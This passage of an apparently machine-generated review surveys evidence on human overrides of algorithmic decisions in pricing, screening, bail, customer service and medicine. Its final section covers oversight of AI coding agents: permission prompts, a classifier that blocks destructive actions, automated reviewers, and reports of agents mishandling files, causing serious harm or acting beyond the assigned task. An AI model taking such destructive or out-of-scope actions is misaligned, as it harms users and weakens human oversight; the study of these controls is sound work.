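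The good overrides are harder to explain. Huelden and colleagues point to managers' knowledge of fashion trends, which changes quickly and is hard to turn into data. But a ranking based on the algorithm's own forecast could recognise the good overrides, which suggests that this knowledge is not the full explanation. The researchers also suggest that the guardrails prevent the algorithm from making some large price cuts that managers can still make. Some managers may therefore have earned money by taking risks that the algorithm's forecast supported but its guardrails ruled out. Zalando could get part of that benefit by loosening the guardrails, but then no person would check the most drastic cuts.

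### Deciding in advance which cases need people

Zalando ranks overrides after a manager has proposed them. An organisation can also sort cases first and send only some of them to a person. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer, in *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, studied this option at an American company that sells aluminium and steel to other businesses. Its salespeople set a price for each order, often after talking to the client.

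The researchers built a separate model of each salesperson, which learned from past quotes how that person weighed factors such as the cost of the metal, the size of the order and the identity of the client. The models did not learn which prices had been most profitable, so they could repeat a salesperson's bad habits as well as the good ones. But they applied each salesperson's policy consistently, whereas the salesperson may price differently after losing money that morning or give too much weight to a vivid remark on the phone.

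A field experiment covered more than 2,000 quotes over eight working days. For a randomly chosen set of these quotes, salespeople saw the price suggested by their own model and could accept it, adjust their price or ignore it. Average profit per product requested was $10.95 (11%) higher when they saw the suggestion, because it moved their prices closer to the model's. The same salespeople handled quotes with and without suggestions, so some of the benefit may have carried over to the quotes without them, in which case 11% is an underestimate.

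The company considered it too risky to let the models set prices by themselves, so the evidence on full automation and on sorting comes from simulations. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer estimated how likely clients were to accept different prices and calculated the expected profit. Expected profit was 4.9% higher than with the salespeople alone when the models priced every quote. It was 7.8% higher when another model assigned each quote to either the salesperson or their model, depending on which it predicted would earn more. Salespeople received the more complex orders, such as those with more items or with metal that needed processing. They may also learn things in conversation that the models lack, such as that a client needs the order urgently and would pay more. The simulated gains depend on the demand estimates and are not comparable with the 11% from real quotes, so they do not show that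 giving advice works better than sorting.

A Swedish trial tested sorting directly, in breast cancer screening. The usual procedure there is for two radiologists to read every mammogram, which finds more cancers than one reader but takes a great deal of specialists' time. In the trial, an AI system gave each scan in one group a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of scans at each score. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the rules:

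- One radiologist read scans with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
- Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone.
- For scores of 8 and above, the AI marked suspicious areas, but radiologists read the scan without the marks first.
- Radiologists had instructions to call back women in the riskiest 1% for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

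This procedure uses a second reader for only a tenth of the scans, so it needs 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, or 45% fewer. In practice, the reduction was about 44%.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the full results, which cover nearly 106,000 women, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (January 2026). Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% under standard double reading. Radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. Interval cancers, which come to light between screenings, were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The researchers had decided beforehand that a rise of up to 20% would be acceptable given the time saved, so the trial met its main goal.

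Interval cancers reveal mistakes on scans that radiologists passed as normal. Unlike a wrongly refused loan, a missed cancer is often discovered later because it keeps growing. The screening programme could therefore check its delegation rule for both false alarms and missed cancers, provided it waited two years.

*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, while interval cancers were only slightly less common with AI (1.55 per 1,000, against 1.76). In total, doctors diagnosed about 1.2 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group. Some of these would probably have appeared after the follow-up period, and finding them early may have helped. Others might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure this overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

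The trial probably succeeded because the score was good at identifying the scans where a second opinion was useful, which is also where the value-of-review formula would assign one. In earlier studies of the same software, 87–90% of screen-detected cancers were in the group with a score of 10. But the trial also gave radiologists the scores and the marks, so its results cannot separate the benefit of sorting the scans from that of the extra information.

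Another trial went further and let the AI clear low-risk scans without a radiologist. France's Institut national du cancer summarises the design, in which 31,301 women's mammograms went through both this procedure and standard double reading. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that radiologists had to read only about a third of the scans. The procedure detected 15% more cancers but also called back nearly 15% more women. In the Swedish trial's interim results, 2.2% of women were called back with AI and 2.0% without. A clinic with very few radiologists might accept the extra callbacks, although each one also takes up specialists' time.

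### Taking over a conversation that is going badly

In customer service, unlike with scans, the AI's failed attempts can annoy the customer before a human agent takes over. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem on Taobao, an online marketplace run by the Chinese company Alibaba, in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*.

Alibaba's AI agent, built around a large language model, handled chats about standard problems. It inferred the likely problem from the customer's orders and earlier chats, asked follow-up questions and offered a solution from the company's standard procedures. A worker supervised each of these chats. One monitoring algorithm looked for requests that had moved beyond what the agent could do, and another looked for signs of frustration. Either algorithm could escalate the chat to the worker, who could also take over without waiting for an alert.

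The experiment involved 647 workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024. For the first two weeks, all the workers handled every chat themselves. From 15 to 31 August, 302 randomly chosen workers supervised the agent on standard problems and handled the other chats themselves, while the other 345 worked as before. The standard problems made up only 5.8% of all chats.

On those chats, supervised AI cut the average length by about a sixth, but customers' ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back about the same problem within seven days did not clearly change, though a more detailed analysis by the hour found a rise of 2.5 percentage points. The AI may therefore have solved slightly fewer problems, but the fall in customers' opinion of the service is much clearer.

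To see where the ratings fell, Wang and colleagues matched each of the AI's chats with one that a worker had handled alone, based on the type of problem, the mood and urgency of the customer's first message, and the worker's record, among other things. The table compares the two sets of chats. Its changes in length are ordinary percentages converted from the study's logarithmic estimates, so the larger ones differ from those in the paper.

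| What happened in the AI's chat | Share of chats | Length | Rating | Customers who came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody took over | 35% | −48% | −0.86 | No clear change |
| Algorithm escalated a technical problem | 44% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Worker took over before any alert | 12% | +10% | −0.52 | −3 percentage points (weak evidence) |
| Algorithm escalated an upset customer | 9% | +50% | −0.93 | +6 percentage points |

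Human takeover worked well for technical problems, though it made the chat longer, but much less well once the customer was upset. Escalations involving upset customers tended to come late in the conversation, after frustration had built up, whereas technical escalations and workers' own interventions came much earlier. Wang and colleagues conclude that early takeover lets workers step in while the conversation can still be rescued.

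The researchers also found that workers put less effort into chats with upset customers. Workers sent an average of 8.9 messages after taking over these chats, compared with 10.0 after a technical escalation, and were less likely to take the initiative in explaining or following up. Their messages showed about as much empathy in both cases. The researchers suspect that workers give up on customers who seem impossible to satisfy. Pay may have contributed, because Alibaba's quality bonus did not apply to the types of chat that the agent could handle. However, the drop of about a tenth in messages is small compared with the fall of almost a full point in the rating.

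The comparison probably makes late takeover look worse than it is. It matches chats in which customers became upset with chats that began similarly, but many customers in the matched chats would have stayed calm whoever helped them. Workers who stepped in early may also have chosen chats that looked easy to rescue. The experiment randomised which workers had the AI but not when they took over, so the evidence on timing is suggestive. A direct test would randomly vary how much frustration triggers an alert. A more sensitive setting would save some conversations but interrupt others that the AI would have finished well.

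Late takeover also explains only part of the fall in ratings. When each group's change is weighted by its share of chats, well over half of the fall comes from chats in which nobody took over. Those customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem, so they seem to have got an adequate answer but not enjoyed talking to the agent. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the AI's style of communication, which a better escalation rule would not have done much to fix.

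Workers who supervised the AI finished their other chats about 2% faster than the comparison group and received ratings 0.09 points higher on them. They handled as many chats at once as before but switched away from these other chats less often, presumably because the AI's chats needed less of their attention. The other chats were also the ones that earned them a quality bonus.

The gain of 0.09 was small, but it applied to 94% of the chats, which was enough to offset the loss on the rest. Across all chats, length fell by about 3% and ratings did not change significantly. If the two effects on ratings stayed the same size, the overall effect would turn negative once the AI handled more than about 18% of chats. The benefit to other chats might well grow as workers gained more free time, but this experiment cannot show by how much.

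Alibaba could instead have a separate team supervise the AI. Specialists might notice trouble sooner, but they would spend the day with customers the AI had already disappointed and could lose their knowledge of ordinary problems. The company would also lose the benefit to other chats, because that benefit depends on the same people doing both kinds of work.

Alibaba developed this agent in May 2024, and current systems are far more capable. Technical problems would probably cause many fewer escalations today, and a newer model might be more pleasant to talk to. The difficulty of calming someone who has already spent ten minutes without getting the problem solved depends less on the model, so that finding may last longer.

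### When discretion paid

The strongest evidence for discretion in these trials comes from the car-parts buyers' judgement of new products, where the buyers had private information and the tool had little data. Extra discretion also helped the trade-credit lenders in Costello, Down and Mehta's experiment. But people who are allowed to override a tool also do so when they have no extra information. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studied packers in Alibaba's warehouses, where an algorithm chooses the box for each order and the sequence for packing the items. The packers departed from its instructions on 5.8% of packages, and this slowed packing overall.

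Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons for these departures. Sometimes the packer had information that the algorithm lacked and found a better solution. At other times the packer wanted to avoid a complicated solution, perhaps by taking a larger box instead of packing a small one tightly. The researchers designed a new algorithm that accounted for likely departures rather than forbidding them, and randomly assigned orders to the new version or the old one. On the targeted packages, packers switched to a larger box 23.8% of the time with the new version, compared with 29.5% with the old, and average packing time was 4.5% lower. An override can thus be useful to the organisation even when the person hasn't found a better solution, because it shows that the instruction is awkward to follow.

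In most of these trials, people were not especially good at choosing where to use their discretion. The car-parts buyers overrode the tool on mature products too, and Zalando's managers proposed both profitable and unprofitable discounts. But the features that separated good uses of discretion from bad ones were often known beforehand: the age of a product, the forecast margin, the complexity of an order, the risk score of a scan. An organisation can write such features into a delegation or override rule, but it first needs outcomes to check them against. A rule based on the algorithm's own forecasts may also block a manager who has noticed something new.

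Stepping in early seems to help when delay makes the case worse, as in a conversation. It is less obviously useful for pricing, since a manager who waits a week may learn how a product is selling. It also requires someone to be watching, and the average Taobao worker had about three chats open at once.

These results bear on whether organisations learn mainly through their routines. The parts retailer had not learned from daily practice alone when its buyers were worth following, nor had Zalando learned which overrides made money. Both found out by breaking the routine in a randomly chosen part of the business. In the warehouses, the lesson was then built into the algorithm, which fits the rival view that learning accumulates in models. The buyers' knowledge of new products, however, depends on regular conversations with suppliers, which no single experiment could have replaced.

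### What a trial lasting weeks can miss

Zalando's experiments ended after about two weeks, but fashion stock loses value over a season. Blocking the managers' discounts left many more clothes unsold, and the company might later have had to clear them at even lower prices. A short trial measures the immediate loss of margin from a discount but can easily miss what the stock would eventually have sold for. The parts retailer had a stronger reason to run its trial for a year, since its stock turns over only about once a year and a few weeks of sales would have provided very little evidence.

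Rare disasters are also easy to miss in a short trial. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, recall unsupervised pricing algorithms that priced a textbook at $23 million and sold thousands of products for a penny, which cost many small sellers as much as £100,000. A company could run several two-week trials without seeing such a failure, and conclude that its managers' right to intervene was worthless. A guardrail such as a minimum price would prevent some of these failures more cheaply than a person could, but only those that somebody had anticipated.

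People also adapt to a rule once they know about it. Zalando's category managers did not know that the company was blocking their overrides, so they had no reason to change what they proposed. Under a permanent filter, they might prepare their proposals more carefully, look for discounts that would pass, or stop trying. At the metals company, the problem would develop more slowly. Its models learned from prices that salespeople had set by themselves, but if the salespeople follow the suggestions, later models will learn partly from prices that earlier models suggested. Balasubramanian, Ye and Xu warned about this narrowing of experience, and an eight-day experiment is far too short to detect it.

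Even with two years of follow-up, the Swedish trial does not show how the procedure would affect the training of radiologists. It relied on experienced radiologists to read most scans alone. If a clinic adopts the same rule and its radiologists do 44% fewer readings, new radiologists will have fewer chances to gain that experience, and the effect on detection may not appear for many years.

It will be hard to tell from Taobao's experiment whether customers got used to the AI or workers became better at stepping in. Alibaba gave the agent to all of its workers on 1 September 2024, the day after the trial ended, so it no longer had a comparison group.

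## Records of overrides in deployed systems

Few organisations randomise their rules, but many record what the AI recommended and what people did instead. These override logs cover years of ordinary work, so they can reveal slow changes and differences between people that a two-week trial would miss. Their weakness is that people chose which recommendations to override, so the overridden cases differ from the rest, often in ways the logs do not record.

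### What a log contains

An entry needs at least the case, the recommendation, the final decision, the date and the person who decided. It is much more useful if it also includes the reason for an override, the facts available at the time and the outcome.

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca analysed a fairly typical log that the fashion chain Zara keeps of its end-of-season sales. For each product group, country and week, it contains the stock, the units sold, the price an algorithm recommended and the price the manager chose. It does not show the manager's reasons or what a rejected price would have earned.

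Careless record-keeping can make much of a large log unusable. Preti, in *Artificial Intelligence In Healthcare Organizations*, started with 1.59 million AI recommendations on drug doses for dialysis patients but could analyse only 584,379. Most of the excluded records had doctor identifiers that appeared more than 200 times a month, which probably meant that several people were sharing each one. An organisation with shared accounts can still count its overrides but can't tell which doctors' overrides were good.

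Even an accurate log records only whether people followed a recommendation, and they may have followed it without believing it. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) describes judges who selectively invoked risk scores in pretrial hearings to justify harsh decisions. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. One explanation is that a recommendation protects the judge from blame if the defendant later commits a crime.

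### Judging an override when half the outcomes are missing

Bail decisions have the same selective labels problem as loans. Judges may also override an algorithm only because they want to release more people than its designers did, rather than because they predict risk differently.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) avoided both difficulties in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They studied 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large city in the mid-Atlantic region of the United States. By law, the judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court appearance or be arrested for a new crime. The algorithm recommended detention for the 16% of defendants with the highest risk score for new crimes. Judges overrode 54% of these recommendations and 12% of the recommendations to release.

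The method compares each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

1. The researchers took all defendants with risk scores below a certain cut-off. Judges worked in rotation, so which judge a defendant got was largely a matter of chance, and each judge saw a similar mix of people.
2. For this group, they plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the defendants whom that judge released. They extended the trend to a release rate of 100%, which gave an estimate of misconduct if every defendant in the group went free.
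3. They repeated this for other cut-offs, to estimate how much misconduct the algorithm would allow at each release rate.
4. They compared each judge's actual misconduct rate with the algorithm's at that judge's release rate.
5. Some judges look good or bad by luck, so the researchers adjusted for chance before estimating what share of judges did better or worse than the algorithm.

For example, following every recommendation would mean releasing 84.5% of defendants, with an estimated misconduct rate of 13.8%. If a judge also released 84.5% but 17% of those defendants committed misconduct, the judge's choices added about three percentage points to the misconduct rate. A judge who agreed with the algorithm's ranking but preferred to release more people would show no difference, because the comparison would use the judge's higher release rate.

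About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69% did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release, though this estimate has a wide margin of error. The judges did this poorly even though pretrial tools are only modestly accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that, given one defendant who will commit misconduct and one who won't, common tools rank the pair correctly only about 64–73% of the time.

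The conclusion depends on extending the trend correctly and on judges pursuing the aim that the law sets. Other ways of extending the trend gave similar results, as did counting only violent crime or weighting each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. But these judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, so they had much less chance to learn something new than the Chinese loan officers, who met each applicant for half an hour. The study is therefore strong evidence against quick overrides based on a file, but weaker evidence against overrides in general.

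The misconduct rate among released defendants can also fall while the number who commit misconduct rises. Angelova and colleagues estimate that releasing everyone would lower the rate from 15.9% to 14.7%. But only 83% of defendants are currently released, so the number who commit misconduct would rise from about 13 to 15 per 100 defendants.

### What the better judges did differently

Estimates for individual judges were too noisy to show which judges were in the best 10%. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared the judges who very probably did worse than the algorithm with all the other judges, so their "better" group probably includes some who were no better than the algorithm.

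The better judges overrode recommendations about as often as the other judges, and for similar kinds of defendant. Experience, gender, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict which judges were better, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among them.

Both groups also used the algorithm's inputs similarly, so the difference probably came from how they used private information. The weaker judges were less willing to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more willing to release people with warning signs that did predict it, such as a pretrial officer's note that the defendant might be dangerous. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones reported giving more weight to mental health, drug use and money, and less to race.

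The weaker judges also reacted more to dramatic events. After an unrelated defendant was accused of a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate barely changed.

Most of these judges seem to have used their private information badly. A rule that allows an override whenever the person knows something the AI doesn't would allow overrides based on the telephone number as well as the mental-health history.

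### Should only some people have discretion?

One response is to let the best judges override the algorithm and make the rest follow it. Judges' skill appears to last. If a judge's misconduct rate was one point above the algorithm's in the first half of their cases, after adjusting for chance, it was about 0.7 points above it in the second half.

It is hard to identify the right people. The judges in the study averaged about 600 cases each, which was still too few to rank them reliably. A company that ranked its reviewers on fifty overrides each a year would often reward luck. Personal characteristics are little help, and using a former police career in place of a track record would be crude and probably unfair.

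An organisation that requires someone to follow every recommendation also loses the evidence it would need to restore their discretion, because it can't see whether their judgement improves. It could instead let people with weak records propose overrides for a stronger colleague to approve, and keep a record of the proposals. This would take up stronger colleagues' time, but it would also let newcomers build a record.

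The field experiments pointed instead to allowing discretion for certain kinds of case, such as new car parts. That would not separate the better judges from the weaker ones, because both groups overrode the algorithm in similar cases. Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges regular feedback, teaching them which facts matter, and adding to the algorithm the facts that good judges use.

These findings fit the view that organisations keep their lessons mainly in the skill of individuals. The judges worked in the same court, under the same law and with the same reports, yet differences between them persisted. The court's shared routine had evidently not spread the best judges' knowledge to the others.

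### When the tool is at fault

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare workers use a risk score to help decide which reports about children to investigate. A technical fault gave some children the wrong score. The scores were later recalculated, so researchers can identify the wrong ones by comparing them with the correct scores, without waiting for an outcome.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that workers were less likely to follow the faulty scores. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* adds that, after the tool was introduced, a larger share of the cases workers chose to investigate led to services for the family. That is encouraging, but it doesn't cover the children whose cases workers closed without an investigation.

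Cheng and colleagues (2022) then used the county's records to ask whether workers also corrected racial disparities in the tool. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* after the county supplied better data. The table shows the share of children investigated when workers had a choice, and the share if the county had investigated every child with a high-risk score.

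| Who decided | Black children | White children | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers, with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

Workers' overrides therefore made the gap much smaller than it would have been under the tool alone, but hardly smaller than it was before the tool arrived. It is fairer to say that they kept the tool from widening the gap. The figures also can't show which gap would best match the children's needs.

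The new data also reversed a result about accuracy. In the original analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children, and workers using it were right for 46.5%. In the corrected analysis, the figures were 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for the workers. The county had provided more reliable identifiers for the children and a better way to exclude families with open cases, and the number of records fell from 51,750 to 35,697. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which was more accurate. They also point out that workers were not trying to predict the same outcomes as the tool, and that a decision to investigate can affect what happens to the child.

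The finding on disparities may well not apply elsewhere. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that giving workers access to an algorithm reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children, so the tool seems to have corrected the workers' decisions there. Only about a third of the bail judges produced smaller racial disparities than the bail algorithm. Overriding can reduce a tool's disparities when staff are less biased than the tool, but an organisation can't assume that they are. To check, it would need its own figures for all three rows of the Allegheny table, including those from before it introduced the tool.

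### Overriding out of habit

In Zara's winter sales of 2010, the managers who set prices for whole countries followed only 61.0% of a pricing algorithm's recommendations where Zara owned the stores, and 46.4% where franchise companies did. Often the algorithm recommended leaving a price alone and the manager cut it anyway. The managers had a good reason to follow the algorithm, because it had raised revenue from end-of-season sales by 5.8% in a 2008 pilot and the company paid them in proportion to revenue.

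The managers still followed an older rule of thumb, cutting the price if the stock would otherwise outlast the sale. The algorithm optimised for revenue, which can mean leaving some clothes unsold. Managers overrode it more often, and by larger amounts, the longer the stock was likely to last. They also tended to merge price categories, which left them fewer prices to set. When there were more categories, managers in countries where Zara owned the stores overrode more, while franchise managers overrode slightly less, perhaps because they were glad to leave the extra work to the algorithm.

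Zara tried to change this without restricting managers' discretion. In 2011 it began showing them their revenue as a percentage of the full-price value of their initial stock, but this had no clear effect. In 2012 it added each manager's figure from the same week a year earlier, which let managers see whether their results had changed. Franchise managers' adherence then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to that of managers in countries where Zara owned the stores.

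The evidence for this effect is reasonable but not conclusive. Zara made each change everywhere at once, and the comparison group had helped to improve the tool's screens. Adherence rose by 15 points among the franchise managers who had followed the algorithm least and fell by 5 among those who had followed it most. Part of that pattern may be regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Revenue performance also improved between 2010 and 2013, but other things could have changed over those three years.

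Habit also seems to matter in the dialysis clinics. The AI there recommends doses of a drug for anaemia, a shortage of haemoglobin in the blood. Clinical guidelines set a target range for haemoglobin and advise strongly against the drug above it. Doctors accepted 55.3% of the recommendations, rejected 41.4% and ignored the rest. Preti compared how likely they were to accept different kinds of advice, allowing for differences between patients, doctors and clinics:

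- Doctors were 23 percentage points more likely to accept advice to withhold the drug above the target range than advice to give it within the range.
- They were 37 points less likely to accept advice to withhold it below the range, which contradicts the guidelines. There were only 222 such recommendations.
- They were 30 points more likely to accept a recommendation that kept the patient's previous dose than one that changed it.

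Preti concludes that professional norms and past practice shape doctors' reliance on the AI. This is plausible, but a doctor who already intended to keep the dose would count as accepting the advice even without relying on it. Caution about changing a dose may also be good medicine. Earlier research linked use of the system to better results for patients, but Preti did not test whether the rejected recommendations would have helped.

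Differences between clinics accounted for about 20% of the variation in acceptance of the AI's recommendations, and differences between individual doctors for 9%. This is some of the better evidence that reliance on AI is a shared routine, although clinics also differ in their protocols and perhaps in their patients. It does not contradict the bail study, which measured the quality of people's decisions rather than how often they accepted advice. Colleagues may share a habit of accepting the AI's recommendations and still differ in how well they spot its mistakes.

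### Three measures from an organisation's own log

The override rate is the simplest measure to calculate, but managers can easily read too much into it. For the bail judges it was 18% overall, but it differed greatly between recommendations to release and to detain. In the dialysis clinics, acceptance was above 90% when haemoglobin was clearly too high but below 50% when haemoglobin was under the upper limit of the target range. A clinic could therefore have a low override rate simply because of the patients it treats.

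A change in the override rate is also hard to interpret. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before an election, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, with little change in misconduct by defendants. In some jobs, the rate can still be a useful warning. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which managers who overrode hiring recommendations more often ended up with worse hires. A manager who notices a high rate should look at the overridden cases before telling staff to override less.

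The share of overrides that proved right is a limited measure because it usually covers overrides in only one direction. The averages in the bail study imply that about 70% of defendants released against the algorithm's advice committed no misconduct, compared with roughly 86% of those released on its advice. No such figure exists for defendants whom judges detained against its advice. A fair test needs a comparison at the same release or approval rate, or some randomly chosen test cases.

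Differences in how often reviewers' overrides are right can show who might be worth learning from, but chance alone produces large differences. If twenty reviewers each make fifty overrides, and every override has a 70% chance of being right, the best reviewer will typically score about 82% and the worst about 58%. A simple check is to split the log into two periods and see whether the same people do well in both.

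Case allocation can also distort the spread. If a manager gives the hardest cases to the best reviewers, those reviewers may have the worst record. Assigning at least some cases at random, as the court's rotation roughly did, makes the comparison much fairer. A narrow spread can also mislead, because people who share a habit, as Zara's managers did with leftover stock, can all make the same mistake.

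## Tests and usage data on approving AI agents' actions

The judges, managers and doctors in those override logs received one recommendation at a time. An AI agent may take dozens of actions to finish a single task, so the organisation also has to decide when a person should check its actions.

Suppose a retailer asks an agent to correct the delivery charges on its website. The agent finds the current charges in the company's internal documents, edits the code, runs tests and publishes the change. A person could step in at several points.

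| Rule | What the person sees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Every command before it runs | Approval soon becomes a reflex |
| Approve the plan | The intended steps, in ordinary language | The agent may run into something the plan did not cover |
| Let an automated check decide | Only the actions that a second AI system stops | Nobody sees a harmful action that the check lets through |
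| Review the finished work | The result, such as the changed code | It comes too late for an action that nobody can undo |

Most organisations will want a mixture of oversight methods. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software practitioners set limits beforehand, watch the agent as it works or review the result, and adjust the amount of oversight to the risk, their trust in the agent and the time they have.

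An approval setting may also work differently from how a company expects. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. With Anthropic's Claude set to "Needs approval", an AI reviewer sometimes approved an action, such as creating an email draft, without telling the user.

### What people do with permission prompts

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented.

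Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click without reading. That may be true, but the figure alone is weak evidence for it, because most of the commands were probably safe. OpenAI's automated reviewer for its own coding agent approves about 99% of the actions that reach it, so a high approval rate does not by itself show inattention.

Users may reject plans more often than single prompts partly because a plan combines many decisions and so gives them more to object to. If a user has a 3% chance of rejecting each prompt, the chance of rejecting at least one out of 16 is about 39%. People may well also read plans more carefully.

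Many people turn the prompts off, which is better evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions that the computer carries out directly). A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to decide. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it also approves whatever the script contains. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that a careful approver has to remember the agent's goal, plan and previous actions, and that current interfaces give little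 help.

### Testing people against an automated check

Anthropic's alternative to permission prompts is "auto mode", in which a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking for permission each time.

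To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were taking part in a coding study, but not which behaviour it would measure. During each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands and auto mode blocked 89%.

| | Tester caught it | Tester approved it |
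|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Together, the two checks would have caught 943 commands (89.6%), hardly more than auto mode alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed. They added little as a second check because they rarely noticed what auto mode's classifier had missed.

Testers also caught a smaller share of dangerous commands as they saw more prompts, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, although testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Even early in a session, testers approved most of the dangerous commands, so an organisation can't assume that asking less often will be enough to make people careful.

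These catch rates can go into the earlier formula for the value of a review. Suppose each prompt takes ten seconds of an engineer's time, worth 25 cents, and a dangerous command does $10,000 of damage. Ignoring safe commands that people wrongly reject, approval by someone as inattentive as the testers is worthwhile if more than about one prompt in 5,400 is dangerous. If auto mode is already running, the person catches so little extra that approval is worthwhile only if more than about one prompt in 230 is dangerous. Manual approval may therefore be better than no check but not worth adding to a good automated one.

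People may well be more careful in their own work than the testers were. The test environment was artificial, so a deleted database would have caused no real harm, and an engineer whose own project is at risk may read commands more closely. Anthropic, which ran the study, also sells the product that performed better. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, and the commands were meant to be obviously dangerous. The exact figure of 13.6% probably won't apply to other workplaces, but the setting alone is unlikely to explain an advantage of this size.

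Anthropic also did not report how many safe commands auto mode would have blocked. This matters because a check that blocked every command would have caught all the dangerous ones. About 10% of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, included a block, which suggests that false alarms are at least tolerable.

### Results from real sessions, and a new default

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded how much harm each session had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" here means at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

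This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but users chose which mode to use, and some may have kept manual approval for the work in which a mistake would be most serious. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto-mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, auto mode would have had more serious harm per session, despite its lower percentage. The production data are therefore reassuring about auto mode, but on their own they do not show that it is safer.

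From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on the individual and team plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had already chosen another setting. Large business customers had longer to decide. OpenAI had taken a similar step in April. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or denies any action that would take the coding agent outside its restricted workspace. According to OpenAI, the coding agent stops for human approval about 200 times less often with this reviewer than with manual approval.

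The supplier's new default changed the delegation rule at any company that had never chosen a permission setting. Anthropic drew a lesson from many customers' sessions and built it into the product, which gives some support to the view that suppliers do much of the learning. Administrators can still set a different default or turn auto mode off. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) sensibly starts its list of questions for organisations with which permission mode each group of staff starts in and who may change it.

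Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, meaning the live systems that customers depend on. People missed most of the dangerous commands in one test, so this advice makes more sense if such reviews are rare and go to someone who knows the system and has time to look. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that an organisation should treat human attention as a limited budget, because a reviewer can read every request when there are five a day but not when there are five hundred. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft has likewise argued for escalating only uncertain or higher-impact actions.

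The automated check then has to pick the right actions to refer to the user. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports a small independent example from the preparations for a user study. An AI model could either allow each of 18 actions or refer it to the user. It referred all seven that went beyond the assigned task, along with three that the task required. Users would therefore see ten prompts instead of 18, and most of the ten would deserve a refusal, which should make users less likely to approve out of habit.

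### Who decides what in practice

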